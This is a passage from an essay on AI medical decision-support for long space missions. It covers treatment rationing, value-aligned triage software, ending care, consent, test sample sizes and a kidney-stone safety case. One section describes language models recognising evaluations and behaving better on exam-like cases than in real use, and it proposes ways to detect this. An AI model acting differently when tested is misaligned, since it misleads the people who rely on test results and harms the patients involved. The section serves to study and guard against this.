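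In each case, a different rule disagrees with the majority. But the figures count only the people who would take the drug, which matters in the last row. Suppose the other five have a 95% chance of getting home with the pilot and an 80% chance without. Treating the pilot then saves about another 0.60 × 0.15 × 5 = 0.45 people, for a total of 1.05, so treating the pilot is also the best choice when all lives are counted.

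Much of the argument for mission survival is therefore also an argument for saving the most lives. The rest concerns the mission's work, such as collecting rock samples, which seems a poor reason to let someone die. NASA's *3.0 Health and Medical Care*, part of the agency's current standard, assumes in its discussion of evacuation that preserving life comes before preserving the mission.

In the first row, the totals differ by only 0.03. If the true chance of falling ill were 85%, treating the geologist would save slightly more lives. Displaying only "keep the drug" would hide how close the decision was, so the software should show both totals and the estimates behind them. The crew should first look for a way to avoid the choice, such as another antibiotic.

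### Who should choose the rule?

The crew should choose the rule for sharing out scarce treatment before departure, together with the agency that sends them and doctors who have no stake in the mission. Nobody knows then who will fall ill, so it is harder to favour oneself, though the pilot already knows that a rule that puts the mission's survival first favours pilots. Each crew member should therefore have to agree to the rule, and be free to withdraw from the mission if they don't. The software can then apply it.

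NASA has sought ethical advice on a related decision, whether to fly missions that don't meet its existing health standards. The Institute of Medicine's *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight*, published in 2014, sets out six principles: avoiding harm, beneficence, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, respect for autonomy, fairness, and fidelity. These are most useful before launch, when astronauts can still decline to go. They don't settle who gets a scarce antibiotic, since fairness could mean treating the sickest person or giving everyone an equal chance.

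Hospitals have more specific plans for shortages, called crisis standards of care. Under these plans, staff in a disaster may aim for the greatest benefit to the population instead of the best care for each patient. In many plans, a triage officer who isn't treating any of the patients decides who gets treatment, so doctors don't have to choose between their own patients. A crew of six can't separate these roles, because the medical officer is everyone's caregiver and probably their friend. Physicians on Earth could act as triage officers when the decision can wait for a reply.

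Crisis standards can also be discriminatory. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US civil rights officials investigated a complaint that Alabama's plan could deny ventilators to people with intellectual disabilities, and the state withdrew the plan. A ship's rule for rationing treatment needs outside review for the same reason, especially since a shortage on the way to Mars could last until the crew gets home.

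### Software that shares a medic's values

Another approach is to give software the values of someone its users trust. In its In the Moment programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has been trying this with battlefield triage, the sorting of casualties by who should be treated first. DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals decisions made by a person, an ordinary algorithm and an algorithm aligned with human values, without saying which was which, and then ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

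*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios that test six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (how far a patient's conduct should affect their treatment). In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), the unadjusted model treats a thief before another patient because the thief's injuries are more serious. A model set to give moral desert a lot of weight might choose the other patient.

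*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes an attribute called "volume of life" that closely matches the antibiotic case. A medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured people if that saves more lives, while one who scores low may concentrate on the most severely injured person.

The team estimates a medic's attributes from their answers to difficult cases, then measures how far the software's choices differ from the medic's. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of cases in which the medic and the software choose option $i$, and $M_i$ is the average of the two, the measure (called the Jensen-Shannon divergence) is

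$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence between a medic's choices and the software's is 0 when both choose each option at the same rate and 1 when they never choose the same option. If a medic would save the larger group in 80% of cases and the software would in 50%, the divergence is about 0.07. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 answers per medic for each scenario, but they used fewer and smoothed the results statistically.

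Results so far mostly concern trust. Kitware, which built some of the software, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its aligned models outperformed ordinary ones in the first phase and earned higher trust ratings, but it gives no figures for either. The second phase aims to raise the preference for delegating to aligned software from 60% to 85%. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) links alignment to trust, as its title states.

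Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tried the method on military medics in October 2025. The medics reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. One attribute in the trial was whether a medic would favour a casualty from a similar military background. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no findings.

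That attribute shows why trust is a weak goal. Turek (2024), writing for DARPA, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions, and a medic might willingly delegate to software that shares their favouritism. Software that matched a ship's medical officer would also tend to repeat the officer's choices, so the crew would lose a check on them. Patients have more reason to trust software that follows a rule they agreed to. DARPA's scenarios might be more useful before launch, to help a crew find out where they disagree.

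Some patients may prefer a machine to make these choices because it has no personal ties to anyone on board. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants described machines as unbiased more often than they did health staff. But software can be biased if the rule it follows or the data it was trained on is biased.

### When to stop treatment

A crew may also have to decide whether to keep treating someone. The 2014 NASA standard required the agency to have a policy for ending care but didn't spell it out. In its appendix, NASA gives the example of a patient on the Moon who needs a breathing tube and could use up the others' oxygen. The requirement survived the 2022 revision, and every programme must now have criteria for ending care before flight. NASA describes three situations in which they might apply:

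- treatment is futile;
- the supplies it needs have run out;
- continuing futile treatment would use up supplies that the rest of the crew may need to survive.

A crew could also face a harder case, where a patient might live but treating them would use up supplies the others need. Stopping treatment would then be a decision to ration supplies, not a medical judgement that nothing more can help. Software should give the reason whenever it recommends stopping, so that the crew doesn't mistake one for the other. NASA also requires comfort care, such as pain relief and sedation, for patients who can't survive.

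Predictions of futility are hard to check. If the crew stops treatment whenever the software predicts death, nearly all of those patients will die, and the predictions will look accurate even if some patients could have recovered.

In *Principles for Termination of Medical Care in Austere Analog Environments*, Stephenson, Pratte and Anderson reviewed fields such as military and wilderness medicine for principles that could guide a space crew. They recommend a separate protocol for each relevant condition, which the crew helps to write and rehearses before launch. During the mission, the medical officer stabilises the patient and consults mission control. Experts on Earth then discuss the medical and ethical issues, review the risks, explain the decision and answer the crew's questions.

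With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, the consultation and one round of questions would take at least 80 minutes. In a communications blackout, neither would be possible, and the decision would fall to the medical officer, as it does on Garcia and colleagues' slide. Planners could hold the expert discussion in advance for the most likely cases and require a second crew member to agree to the decision. They also have to decide beforehand who can pronounce a crew member dead, according to NASA's *Mortality Related to Human Spaceflight* (2023).

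### Consent, refusal and privacy

US law requires astronauts to tell NASA how they want it to treat their remains, and NASA has to respect those wishes as far as possible. Astronauts could record their wishes about medical treatment in the same way. In an emergency on Earth, doctors can usually treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would agree, unless they know otherwise. That assumption may be enough for the first few hours on a ship, but it is a weak basis for keeping someone on a ventilator for months.

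Before launch, each astronaut could write down which outcomes they would find unacceptable and who should speak for them. A crewmate who needs the same oxygen has a conflict of interest, so a relative on Earth may be a better choice when there is time to ask. People can change their minds over three years, so the crew should review these wishes during the mission. The software can show the caregiver what a patient wrote, but it shouldn't fill gaps by guessing from the patient's personality.

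On Earth, a conscious adult who understands the consequences can normally refuse treatment, even if they will probably die without it. The same should apply on a ship, and the software shouldn't treat disagreement with its advice as a sign of confusion. A patient who refuses the software's help or its monitoring should still get care from the crew.

Refusing treatment can put others in danger. If a pilot refuses medicine for seizures, the commander can stop them from flying without forcing them to take the drug. The crew can isolate someone who has a contagious infection and refuses an antibiotic. Forced treatment would be very hard to justify if a restriction like these could protect the others.

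To impose these restrictions, the commander needs some medical information. NASA's standard calls for private conversations with doctors on Earth and private transmission of medical data. In the *SDMPH 10-year Anniversary Conference Modified Delphi Study*, disaster-medicine experts strongly supported encrypting patients' identities in AI tools. But encryption can't keep a condition private when a crewmate can see the screen or notices that someone has missed a spacewalk.

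Usually the commander needs to know only what the patient can't safely do. "No spacewalks for two weeks" is enough, whether the cause is depression or an ear infection. The crew could agree before launch which conditions require fuller disclosure, such as a contagious infection. They should keep the list short, because people who expect the software to report them may hide their symptoms until the symptoms become dangerous.

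### People who never agreed to the rules

Astronauts can read the rules before launch and decide not to go, but people born in a permanently isolated settlement would have no such choice and couldn't leave if they objected. Nobody has faced this situation, so the only guidance available is ethical argument.

The founders can't consent on behalf of their grandchildren, so each generation would need the power to change the rules, including those the software uses to share out treatment. But a majority could use that power to abandon people with expensive chronic illnesses, so some protections should be harder to change. These might include a ban on ranking patients by their usefulness.

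Such a ban would conflict with a mission-survival rule, but that rule is harder to defend here. A child has no duty to complete a mission their grandparents chose, though they still depend on the people who keep the air breathable. A settlement of 1,000 could train several people for each essential job, so it would rarely have to choose between a patient's life and everyone else's safety.

Young children can't consent to treatment or refuse it for themselves. On Earth, a court can overrule parents who refuse life-saving treatment for a child. The settlement would need a panel that could do the same, with members who weren't treating the child and didn't simply repeat the software's advice. The software would also keep these children's medical records from birth. As adults, they should be able to decide who sees those records and whether the software keeps monitoring them.

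The inhabitants might find it hard to question rules they had known all their lives, especially if they had learned medicine from the software that applied them. The founders could help by recording why they chose each rule, which alternatives they rejected and who disagreed.

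## How can the system be tested before anyone depends on it?

Developers can test medical software on old patient records, on actors, in simulators and in clinics before a crew has to rely on it. But a serious error may appear only once in thousands of cases, and most tests so far have kept a doctor within reach. Testers also need to decide how good the software has to be, and they could start with a kind of computer model that NASA already uses to plan medical kits.

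### How good does it have to be?

The models draw on a database that estimates how often each medical condition occurs, what happens to patients with and without treatment, and which supplies the treatment uses. As Levin and colleagues explain, a computer then simulates the same mission thousands of times. In each run, crew members fall ill at random according to those rates, and their outcomes depend on whether the ship has the right supplies. Averaging the runs gives the expected number of deaths and the expected working time lost to illness.

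Antonsen, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating medical risk in human spaceflight*, ran NASA's older model 100,000 times for each of seven missions. One of their measures is the crew health index:

$$\text{CHI} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{quality-adjusted time lost}}{\text{mission length}}\right) \times 100$$

Someone who works at half their usual capacity for ten days loses five days. An index of 100 means a fully functional crew, and 0 means a completely incapacitated one. On a 1,195-day mission with a crew of four, the index was about 15 with no medical care and about 88 with unlimited supplies of everything in the space station's medical kit. (Russell and colleagues quote the same figures but define the index as the percentage of time lost. That is backwards, since it would mean that good care cost the crew most of the mission.)

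Even with unlimited supplies, the risk of a medical death on the longest missions was higher than the 1 in 90 that NASA accepted, at the end of the Space Shuttle programme, as the total risk of losing a crew.

Antonsen and colleagues assume that every diagnosis is right and every treatment works, so their results show the most that medicine could achieve with the station's kit. Developers can adapt the same data to software that makes mistakes. Suppose a condition occurs $c$ times per mission, and the risk of death is $d_T$ with the right treatment and $d_U$ without it. If the software chooses the right treatment with probability $a$, the expected number of deaths is

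$$c\,[\,a\,d_T + (1-a)\,d_U\,]$$

If the condition occurs in one mission out of 20 and kills 2% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones, keeping deaths below 1 in 200 missions requires an accuracy of at least 79%. If it killed only 10% of untreated patients, the crew would meet the same limit with no software at all. (These figures are invented, and they treat a wrong treatment as no worse than none. Where it is worse, the software has to be more accurate.)

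### How much does skill matter?

Russell and colleagues simulated a 26-month mission with a crew of six, using preliminary data from NASA's newer model, IMPACT. Their supplement, *Quantifying the Benefits of a CDSS in LDEM*, gives the full results for different levels of medical skill. It rates reasoning skill, such as interpreting a scan, separately from manual skill, such as inserting a chest tube. It also counts deaths in two ways. In the strict count, patients benefit only if the crew can do everything their treatment requires, while the lenient count gives credit for partial treatment.

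| Reasoning skill | Manual skill | Deaths per mission, lenient count | Deaths per mission, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Basic emergency technician | Same | 0.78 | 2.41 |
| Emergency nurse | Same | 0.38 | 2.41 |
| New medical graduate | Same | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Experienced physician | Same | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Experienced physician | None | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| None | Experienced physician | 2.40 | 2.41 |

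The technician's level is roughly that of a medical officer on the space station today. In their main text, Russell and colleagues give a toll of up to three deaths at that level and a benefit of at least 34% from top-level skill. In the table, however, top-level skill reduces deaths by 95% on the lenient count and 98% on the strict one, so it is unclear why they chose 34%.

On the strict count, nearly all of the improvement comes between the emergency nurse and the new medical graduate. This suggests that, to pass, an astronaut using the software should reason about a case at least as well as a newly qualified doctor. Testing the software alone wouldn't show whether they can, because caregivers may leave out findings or ignore good advice.

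The supplement's conclusion that manual skill had little effect on outcomes holds for deaths, but not for time lost to illness or the number of cases that need a hospital. On the strict count, a crew with a physician's reasoning but no manual skill loses 3,722 hours to illness and has 13.7 cases that need a hospital. With a physician's manual skill as well, the figures fall to 1,181 hours and 2.8 cases. On Mars, patients who need a hospital would have to stay with the crew, so software that only gives good advice would leave much of the problem unsolved.

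The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and it has other large gaps. It uses lunar mission data for a Mars mission and assumes that supplies never run out. NASA does not know how much a trained physician would reduce the risk, according to its *Crew Health and Performance Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

### Do the models match real missions?

Boley, Hilmers and colleagues, in *IMPACT REAL WORLD SYSTEM VALIDATION*, compared the newer model's predictions with the medical events on 53 past space station and shuttle missions. The number of events was within the predicted range for 29 missions, below it for 22 and above it for two. For station missions, 52 of the 119 conditions had occurred too rarely to judge the predictions for them.

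Nobody died on the 53 missions, which was consistent with the predicted risk of death, but this is a weak test. Even if one mission in 50 ended in a medical death, there would be about a one in three chance of no deaths in 53 missions.

The older model overestimated illness on many of these missions, but Antonsen and colleagues expect it to underestimate the risk on the Moon or Mars, partly because it doesn't account for the loss of live support or the injuries from frequent spacewalks.

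The two models also predict different leading causes of death. Kerstman, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *ARTEMIS II MISSION MEDICAL RISK*, ran both for a nine-day flight around the Moon. Both gave a similar expected number of medical events (13.2 and 14.5) and a risk of death of 1 or 2 in 10,000. But the leading causes of death were sepsis, stroke and appendicitis in the older model, and skin infection, toxic smoke and dental abscess in the newer one. In their slides, Kerstman and colleagues warn against using the newer model's results for mission planning yet.

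A longer simulation shows how uncertain individual entries can be. In *Quantifying Medical Risk on a Long Duration Lunar Mission*, Anderson, Fenbert and colleagues simulated a 203-day lunar mission 200,000 times and found an average of 0.30 evacuations per mission. Almost half were for broken wrists, but the fracture rate came from another NASA model, not from observed fractures. Abnormal uterine bleeding was among the five leading causes of death, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to random variation that remained even after so many runs.

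These models are good enough to set rough targets and suggest which illnesses to test first. Testers should include the main causes of death from both models, since a list based on one could leave out the other's leading cause of death.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the software makes no serious errors in $n$ test cases. The testers may simply have been lucky. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean cases in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, called the 95% upper bound. For more than about 30 cases, it is close to

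$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table's last column shows what each bound would mean for a crew that consulted the software 300 times. Anderson and colleagues' lunar mission had about that many medical events, although more than half were exposures to lunar dust.

| Clean test cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a serious error in 300 consultations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Practically 100% |
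| 30 | 9.5% | Practically 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |

Even if NASA's digital assistant made no serious errors in its three scripted cases, the test could rule out only error rates above 63%.

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test cases with no errors. But if those cases are split equally among 100 conditions, each condition gets only 30, and the software could still be wrong about any one condition almost 10% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 for every condition separately would take about 300,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, a physician would need 50,000 hours to mark them, or about 28 years of full-time work.

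Not every condition needs such a strict limit, because a serious error is much less likely with a rash than with sepsis. Applying the limit only to Tran and colleagues' ten priority conditions would reduce the total to 30,000 cases. Large hospitals could collect enough cases of common illnesses such as stroke, but it would be much harder to collect enough cases of an object lodged in the eye, which is also on the list.

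The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that the markers notice every serious error. Developers might turn 30 cases into 3,000 by writing each in 100 different ways. If results for versions of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 answers are worth only about as much as

$$\frac{3000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 59$$

independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5%, not 0.1%. If the markers miss a fifth of serious errors, the testers need 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000.

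One serious error raises the requirement to about 4,740 cases. Even a good system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000. Developers can reasonably fix the fault and test again if they use new cases and report every attempt. Otherwise they could keep testing until they passed by luck. Software that is wrong once in 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-case test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

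### What each kind of test leaves out

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Accuracy on thousands of real illnesses | Findings that nobody recorded |
| Scripted patients | Whether a caregiver and the software reach a good plan together | Rare errors, and findings the caregiver would get wrong |
| Simulators | Emergencies, procedures and the effects of delay | How a real body responds |
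| Injected faults | Whether alarms and fallbacks work | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Silent running | Accuracy on current patients, without risk to them | How people respond to the advice |
| Randomised trials | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, and patients with no hospital to go to |
| Isolation trials with a delay | Whether tired people can manage on their own | Enough serious illness to measure error rates |

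Past records are the cheapest source of large numbers of test cases, but a language model may have been trained on any that were published. Records also can't show what would have happened if the doctors had followed different advice.

In silent running, or shadow mode, the software produces advice that the staff don't see. Penda Health's clinics did something similar in the 2025 study of AI Consult, where the tool produced warnings even for officers who couldn't see them. When the software and the clinician disagree, an independent physician has to decide which was right. If the testers assumed the clinician was always correct, they would mark the software wrong every time it improved on the clinician's decision.

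Randomised trials need many patients if bad outcomes are rare. Suppose treatment fails in 2% of patients and the software would reduce this to 1.5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 10,800 patients in each group, and more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Penda's 2026 trial enrolled 9,691 in total, so its unclear result for treatment failure is not surprising. In a trial meant for ships, the comparison group should also have a good paper protocol.

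The 2026 experiments on delayed suturing lessons and on flipped bits in language models covered only small parts of the problem.

The Canadian Space Agency is testing whole medical systems. *Enabling Earth-Independent Medical Operations* (Mani, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) describes prototypes that connect commercial medical devices, patient records and decision support through one computer. Industrial teams built four in 2023 and three more by March 2025, and the agency is trying them in settings that include remote Indigenous communities in northern Canada. These communities seem well suited for testing because the patients are real and specialists are far away but still reachable.

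In simulated lunar missions, the system detected abnormal heart and circulation readings, guided the crew through the possible diagnoses and recommended fluids. Mani and colleagues use NASA's old levels of care to describe progress. A level describes the kinds of care a system offers, so a system could reach a high level and still often be wrong.

Submarines are another possible test site. Prucka and colleagues note that naval officers are demographically close to astronauts. But the 100 British patrols produced only 106 medical emergencies, and at that rate 3,000 emergencies would take about 2,800 patrols. Isolation trials therefore need staged emergencies as well as real ones. The trials are most useful for finding out whether people keep their skills, maintain the equipment and still follow the procedures after months alone.

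### Removing the doctor step by step

Because every test leaves something out, a sensible programme would combine several and remove human help gradually. Utah's prescription pilot plans to reduce physician review in stages. The programme proposed below is for a crew without a doctor, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Who can step in | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Records, simulators and injected faults | No patient is at risk | 3,000 clean cases for each priority condition, and every fallback works |
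| Silent running in clinics | Clinicians treat everyone as usual | Independent physicians find no more serious errors than the clinicians make |
| Approval first | A clinician checks each plan before the caregiver acts | 300 plans in a row without a serious error |
| Live watching | A clinician watches and interrupts only to prevent harm | 1,000 cases without such an interruption |
| Imposed delay | Advice takes 50 minutes, but a safety doctor watches live | 1,000 cases in which the safety doctor never has to break the delay |
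| Isolated site | Advice is late and evacuation takes days | A full season, with staged emergencies and lost links |
| Lunar mission | Doctors can help with urgent decisions, and evacuation takes up to two weeks | The crew manages its care without relying on either |

The safety doctor lets testers simulate a delay with real patients without letting them come to harm. The caregiver gets no immediate answers, as would happen on the way to Mars, but the doctor can intervene if the patient is in danger. The testers should count each intervention as a serious error. This may be too harsh, because the caregiver might have noticed the mistake a minute later, but testers can't find out without leaving the patient at risk.

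Testers should remove help separately for each condition, because good results with skin infections don't show that the software can handle chest pain with less help. They should also repeat the first two stages for each new version of the model.

Each stage needs stopping rules, which people other than the developers should set in advance. One rule might be to pause after any death or serious injury to which the advice may have contributed. Another might be to stop if the software makes two or more serious errors in the first 300 cases, even if they harmed nobody. This rule would have an 80% chance of stopping software that makes a serious error in one of every 100 cases, but only a 4% chance of stopping a good system that makes one in every 1,000.

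The programme should also stop if the caregivers get worse at working without the software. Counting only the software's errors would not reveal this.

### Illnesses nobody planned for

Test cases cover only illnesses that someone has thought of. According to NASA, only about 40% of the conditions on the older model's list had occurred in space. The list can also be too short. Nobody had expected the clot in the astronaut's neck.

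The chance that the next case will be an illness not yet in the records is roughly the number of illnesses recorded exactly once divided by the total number of cases. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If 500 cases include 15 illnesses seen only once, the chance is about 15 in 500, or 3%. A crew with 100 medical events should then expect almost three that are not in the records. The estimate assumes that future missions resemble past ones, so it is probably too low for the first crew to spend three years away from Earth.

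Testers can't write a case for an illness nobody knows about, but they can simulate one. With a program like the Navy's, they could remove a disease from its list and then give it cases of that disease. This is harder with a language model, because its training text covers nearly every known disease. Testers could instead invent an illness, such as poisoning by a fictional coolant that slows the heart and causes a rash. The software could not get the diagnosis right, so they would score whether it flagged that no known illness fitted, treated the slow heart rate and avoided dangerous drugs.

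### Software that behaves differently in tests

The rule of three also assumes that the software behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of language models. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

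A model that can recognise a test could act differently in one, even without any intent to deceive. Exam cases are usually tidy, contain all the relevant facts and have one right answer. A model trained on thousands of them may reason carefully when a case looks like an exam and less carefully when a tired astronaut types "stomach bad again". In that case, testing it on 3,000 clean exam cases would put a limit on its error rate only in exams.

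Silent running helps because the software receives the same information as it would in real use. Testers can also take real cases and rewrite a randomly chosen half in the style of an exam. If the software orders more tests or misses fewer emergencies in the rewritten half, its exam scores overstate its performance in real use. Finding no difference would be reassuring only about the kinds of behaviour the testers measured.

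A caregiver who knows that a safety doctor is watching may also behave differently, either taking more care or taking less because they expect the doctor to catch mistakes. Unannounced drills would reduce this problem, but they could make a crew doubt a real alarm. Testers would therefore need to agree clear limits on the drills with the crew.

### Testing for decades

A medical system for a mission to the nearest star would have to work for much longer than any trial. To show that a fatal fault occurs less than once in 50 years, testers would need about 150 years of operation without one. They could run 150 copies for a year, but that would not reveal faults that take ten years to develop, such as storage wearing out or the software's own mistakes building up in its records.

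Testers can use heat and radiation to age hardware faster, and they can simulate decades of patients in a few days, but they can't speed up a generation of caregivers learning medicine from the software. They could start a settlement on Earth with no outside medical advice and study it for years, but they would have to evacuate anyone the settlement couldn't treat. The people who left for another star would be the first to live without the possibility of evacuation.

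## What case for safety would justify relying on it?

To justify a crew's reliance on medical software, someone has to show good test results and explain why they are good enough for that crew, ship and use. Engineers call this explanation an assurance case or safety case. It starts with a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The writers divide that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a trial, and they record the doubts that remain.

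NASA researchers have favoured assurance cases for increasingly autonomous machines, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). In medicine, the FDA has asked makers of infusion pumps to submit such cases.

### A case for treating kidney stones on the way to Mars

In weightlessness, bones release calcium into the blood, which makes kidney stones more likely. US astronauts had reported 32 stones after their flights by mid-2016, but the only documented stone during a flight was a Russian cosmonaut's, according to the National Academies' *Risk of Renal Stone Formation* (2018). *Utility of ultrasound in managing acute medical conditions in space* reports that the cosmonaut's pain was so severe that it almost led to an emergency evacuation.

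Crews on exploration missions have no way to treat a kidney stone yet, according to NASA's *Risk of Renal Stone Formation*. The system in this example is therefore hypothetical, although researchers have tested several of its parts. It would guide the medical officer through an ultrasound scan, diagnose the cause of the pain and recommend drugs. It would also guide burst wave lithotripsy, which breaks up stones with ultrasound pulses sent through the skin.

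The top claim might be that a Mars crew using the system can treat kidney stones with no more than a 2% risk, per case, that the patient dies or loses a kidney. (The 2% is invented, as are the operating limits and the figures in the later calculations.) The claim would apply only within limits such as these:

- the patient is an adult with two working kidneys and scans from before launch;
- the stone is no more than 7 millimetres across;
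- the medical officer has practised the scan in the past three months;
- the ship has painkillers, antibiotics and a kit for draining a blocked kidney through the skin;
- Earth can usually reply within an hour or so, but the crew may lose contact for two weeks.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the top claim in two. Developers have to show that the system is safe within its limits and that it remains safe outside them. They need a way to recognise when a case falls outside the limits, and a plan that keeps the risk as low as possible when it does. For a patient with a 9-millimetre stone, the plan could be pain relief, fluids, a drain if the kidney is blocked, and a message to Earth. The software can apply the size limit only if it measures the stone correctly, so developers also need evidence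 that its measurements are accurate.

Within the limits, the case has to cover at least these hazards:

| Hazard | Why the risk should be low enough |
|---|---|
| The scan is too poor to use | The software guides the probe, and the crew can compare the images with earlier ones |
| The pain has another cause, such as appendicitis | The software checks for other causes and reopens the case if the patient doesn't improve as predicted |
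| The stone has trapped an infection behind it | At any sign of infection, a fixed rule blocks lithotripsy and calls for antibiotics and a drain |
| The treatment injures the kidney | The device uses fairly low pressure and has a dose limit |
| Pieces of the stone cause a new blockage | The officer repeats the scan and can drain the kidney |
| The software fails during treatment | The pulses stop, and the officer continues from a paper protocol |

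### How strong is the evidence?

The claim about scans has the most evidence from space. In *Autonomous Medical Officer Support (AMOS) Software Technology Demonstrations*, Ebert, Walton and colleagues describe tests in which space station crew members scanned a crewmate's bladder and kidneys. Software guided them, and they had no pre-flight training in these scans and no help from the ground. A sonographer on Earth later found at least one clinically adequate image for every view except one.

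The researchers excluded one pair of crew members from the analysis because the pair did not follow the protocol for reviewing the initial instructions. That makes sense when testing whether the guidance works for people who have studied it, but a safety case also has to cover a medical officer who skips the instructions because a friend is in agony. One operator scanned with the wrong settings after restarting the exam, and another accidentally flipped the image from left to right. One crew spent 73 minutes on the kidneys, but their last scan of the right kidney took only seven minutes and was better than their first, which is a good reason to require recent practice.

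The software in those tests didn't interpret the images, so the claim about diagnosis needs separate evidence. NASA's digital assistant scored 74% on its one published flank-pain case. Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* describes a demonstration in which the assistant guided a stand-in medical officer through a simulated case of flank pain, including an ultrasound scan for a stone. Ejenta supplied part of the technology. The demonstration suggests that the parts can work together, but one simulated patient isn't enough to estimate how often the assistant would mistake appendicitis for a stone.

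A crew without X-rays or a CT scanner would have only ultrasound images to help tell the two apart. *Utility of ultrasound* notes that on Earth, diagnosing stones with ultrasound rather than CT made no significant difference to adverse events. That is reassuring, but a hospital patient can usually have a CT scan later if the ultrasound leaves doubt.

*Burst wave lithotripsy* (Yuen, Gauhar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 studies of the treatment, only four of them in people. In the largest human trial, with 44 patients, the treatment broke up the stone in 88% of cases and left 49% of patients with no stone visible on a CT scan. There were no serious adverse events, but with so few patients the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 7%. Ruling out a rate above 2% would take about 150 patients without serious harm, even if no other hazard caused any harm. The pieces left in the other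 half of patients may also move differently in weightlessness. Yuen and colleagues say that large trials are still needed.

The claim about infection is the weakest, because none of this evidence shows that a medical officer could recognise an infection trapped behind a stone or insert a drain.

### Taking the clinician out of the case

Manufacturers of medical devices usually manage hazards under ISO 14971, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2019. They identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They should first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training last. Manufacturers have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, because the standard doesn't set one.

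A common way to estimate the probability of harm is to multiply the chance that a dangerous situation arises, $P_1$, by the chance that it then leads to harm, $P_2$:

$$P = P_1 \times P_2$$

Suppose the software overlooks an infection in 2% of stone cases. In a hospital, a clinician reviews its output and catches most of these mistakes in time, so only 5% of the overlooked patients come to serious harm. The risk of serious harm per stone case is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%. On a ship that has lost contact with Earth, nobody reviews the output, and perhaps 50% of the overlooked patients come to serious harm. The risk with the same software is then 1%, which is ten times as high and takes up half of the 2% limit.

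An assurance case written for a hospital would probably support its claims about diagnosis and infection by stating that a clinician reviews the output. Without a clinician, both claims would be unsupported. The lithotripsy device's dose limit would still work, but the evidence for that treatment comes from trials in which clinicians were present.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), requires developers of a cancer-screening program, for example, to record how closely an independent clinician checks its output and to take this into account when they set its acceptable error rates. The method then covers the data, training, testing and installation of the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete published safety case for a car's pedestrian-detecting emergency brake, lists 34 pieces of evidence that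 the process produces. If developers remove the clinician, they have to lower the acceptable error rates and then revise much of that evidence.

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it would suit a program that finds stones in images better than it would suit a language model that questions the patient.

Two other safeguards could replace some of the clinician's protection: a fixed rule based on temperature and a urine test, and a second model that reads the original images and measurements. If each independently caught 70% of the overlooked infections, the share of patients with an overlooked infection would fall from 2% to 0.18%, and the risk of serious harm to 0.09%, about the same as in the hospital. But both might rely on the same faulty thermometer. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the risk of serious harm would be about 0.2%, twice the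 hospital's. Developers would need to test how often the two safeguards fail together. The medical officer's approval wouldn't provide the missing protection, because someone with 40 hours of training can rarely tell whether a scan shows what the software claims.

The crew could also avoid some urgent decisions. *A Specialized Ultrasound Protocol for NASA's Renal Stone Surveillance and Clinical Practice* describes a method for finding stones in astronauts who have no symptoms. Doctors on Earth could review such scans despite the delay, well before anyone was in pain. Moving stones out while they are small might also prevent infections, according to SpaceRef's *First In Humans Clinical Trial Demonstrates Non-Invasive Expulsion of Kidney Stones*. A Mars crew could schedule a full set of scans a month before the planet passes behind the Sun, leaving time to treat any stones with advice from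 Earth. At the nearest star, the crew would wait eight and a half years for a review of even routine scans, so every safety claim would have to rest on safeguards on board.

### Who argues the other side?

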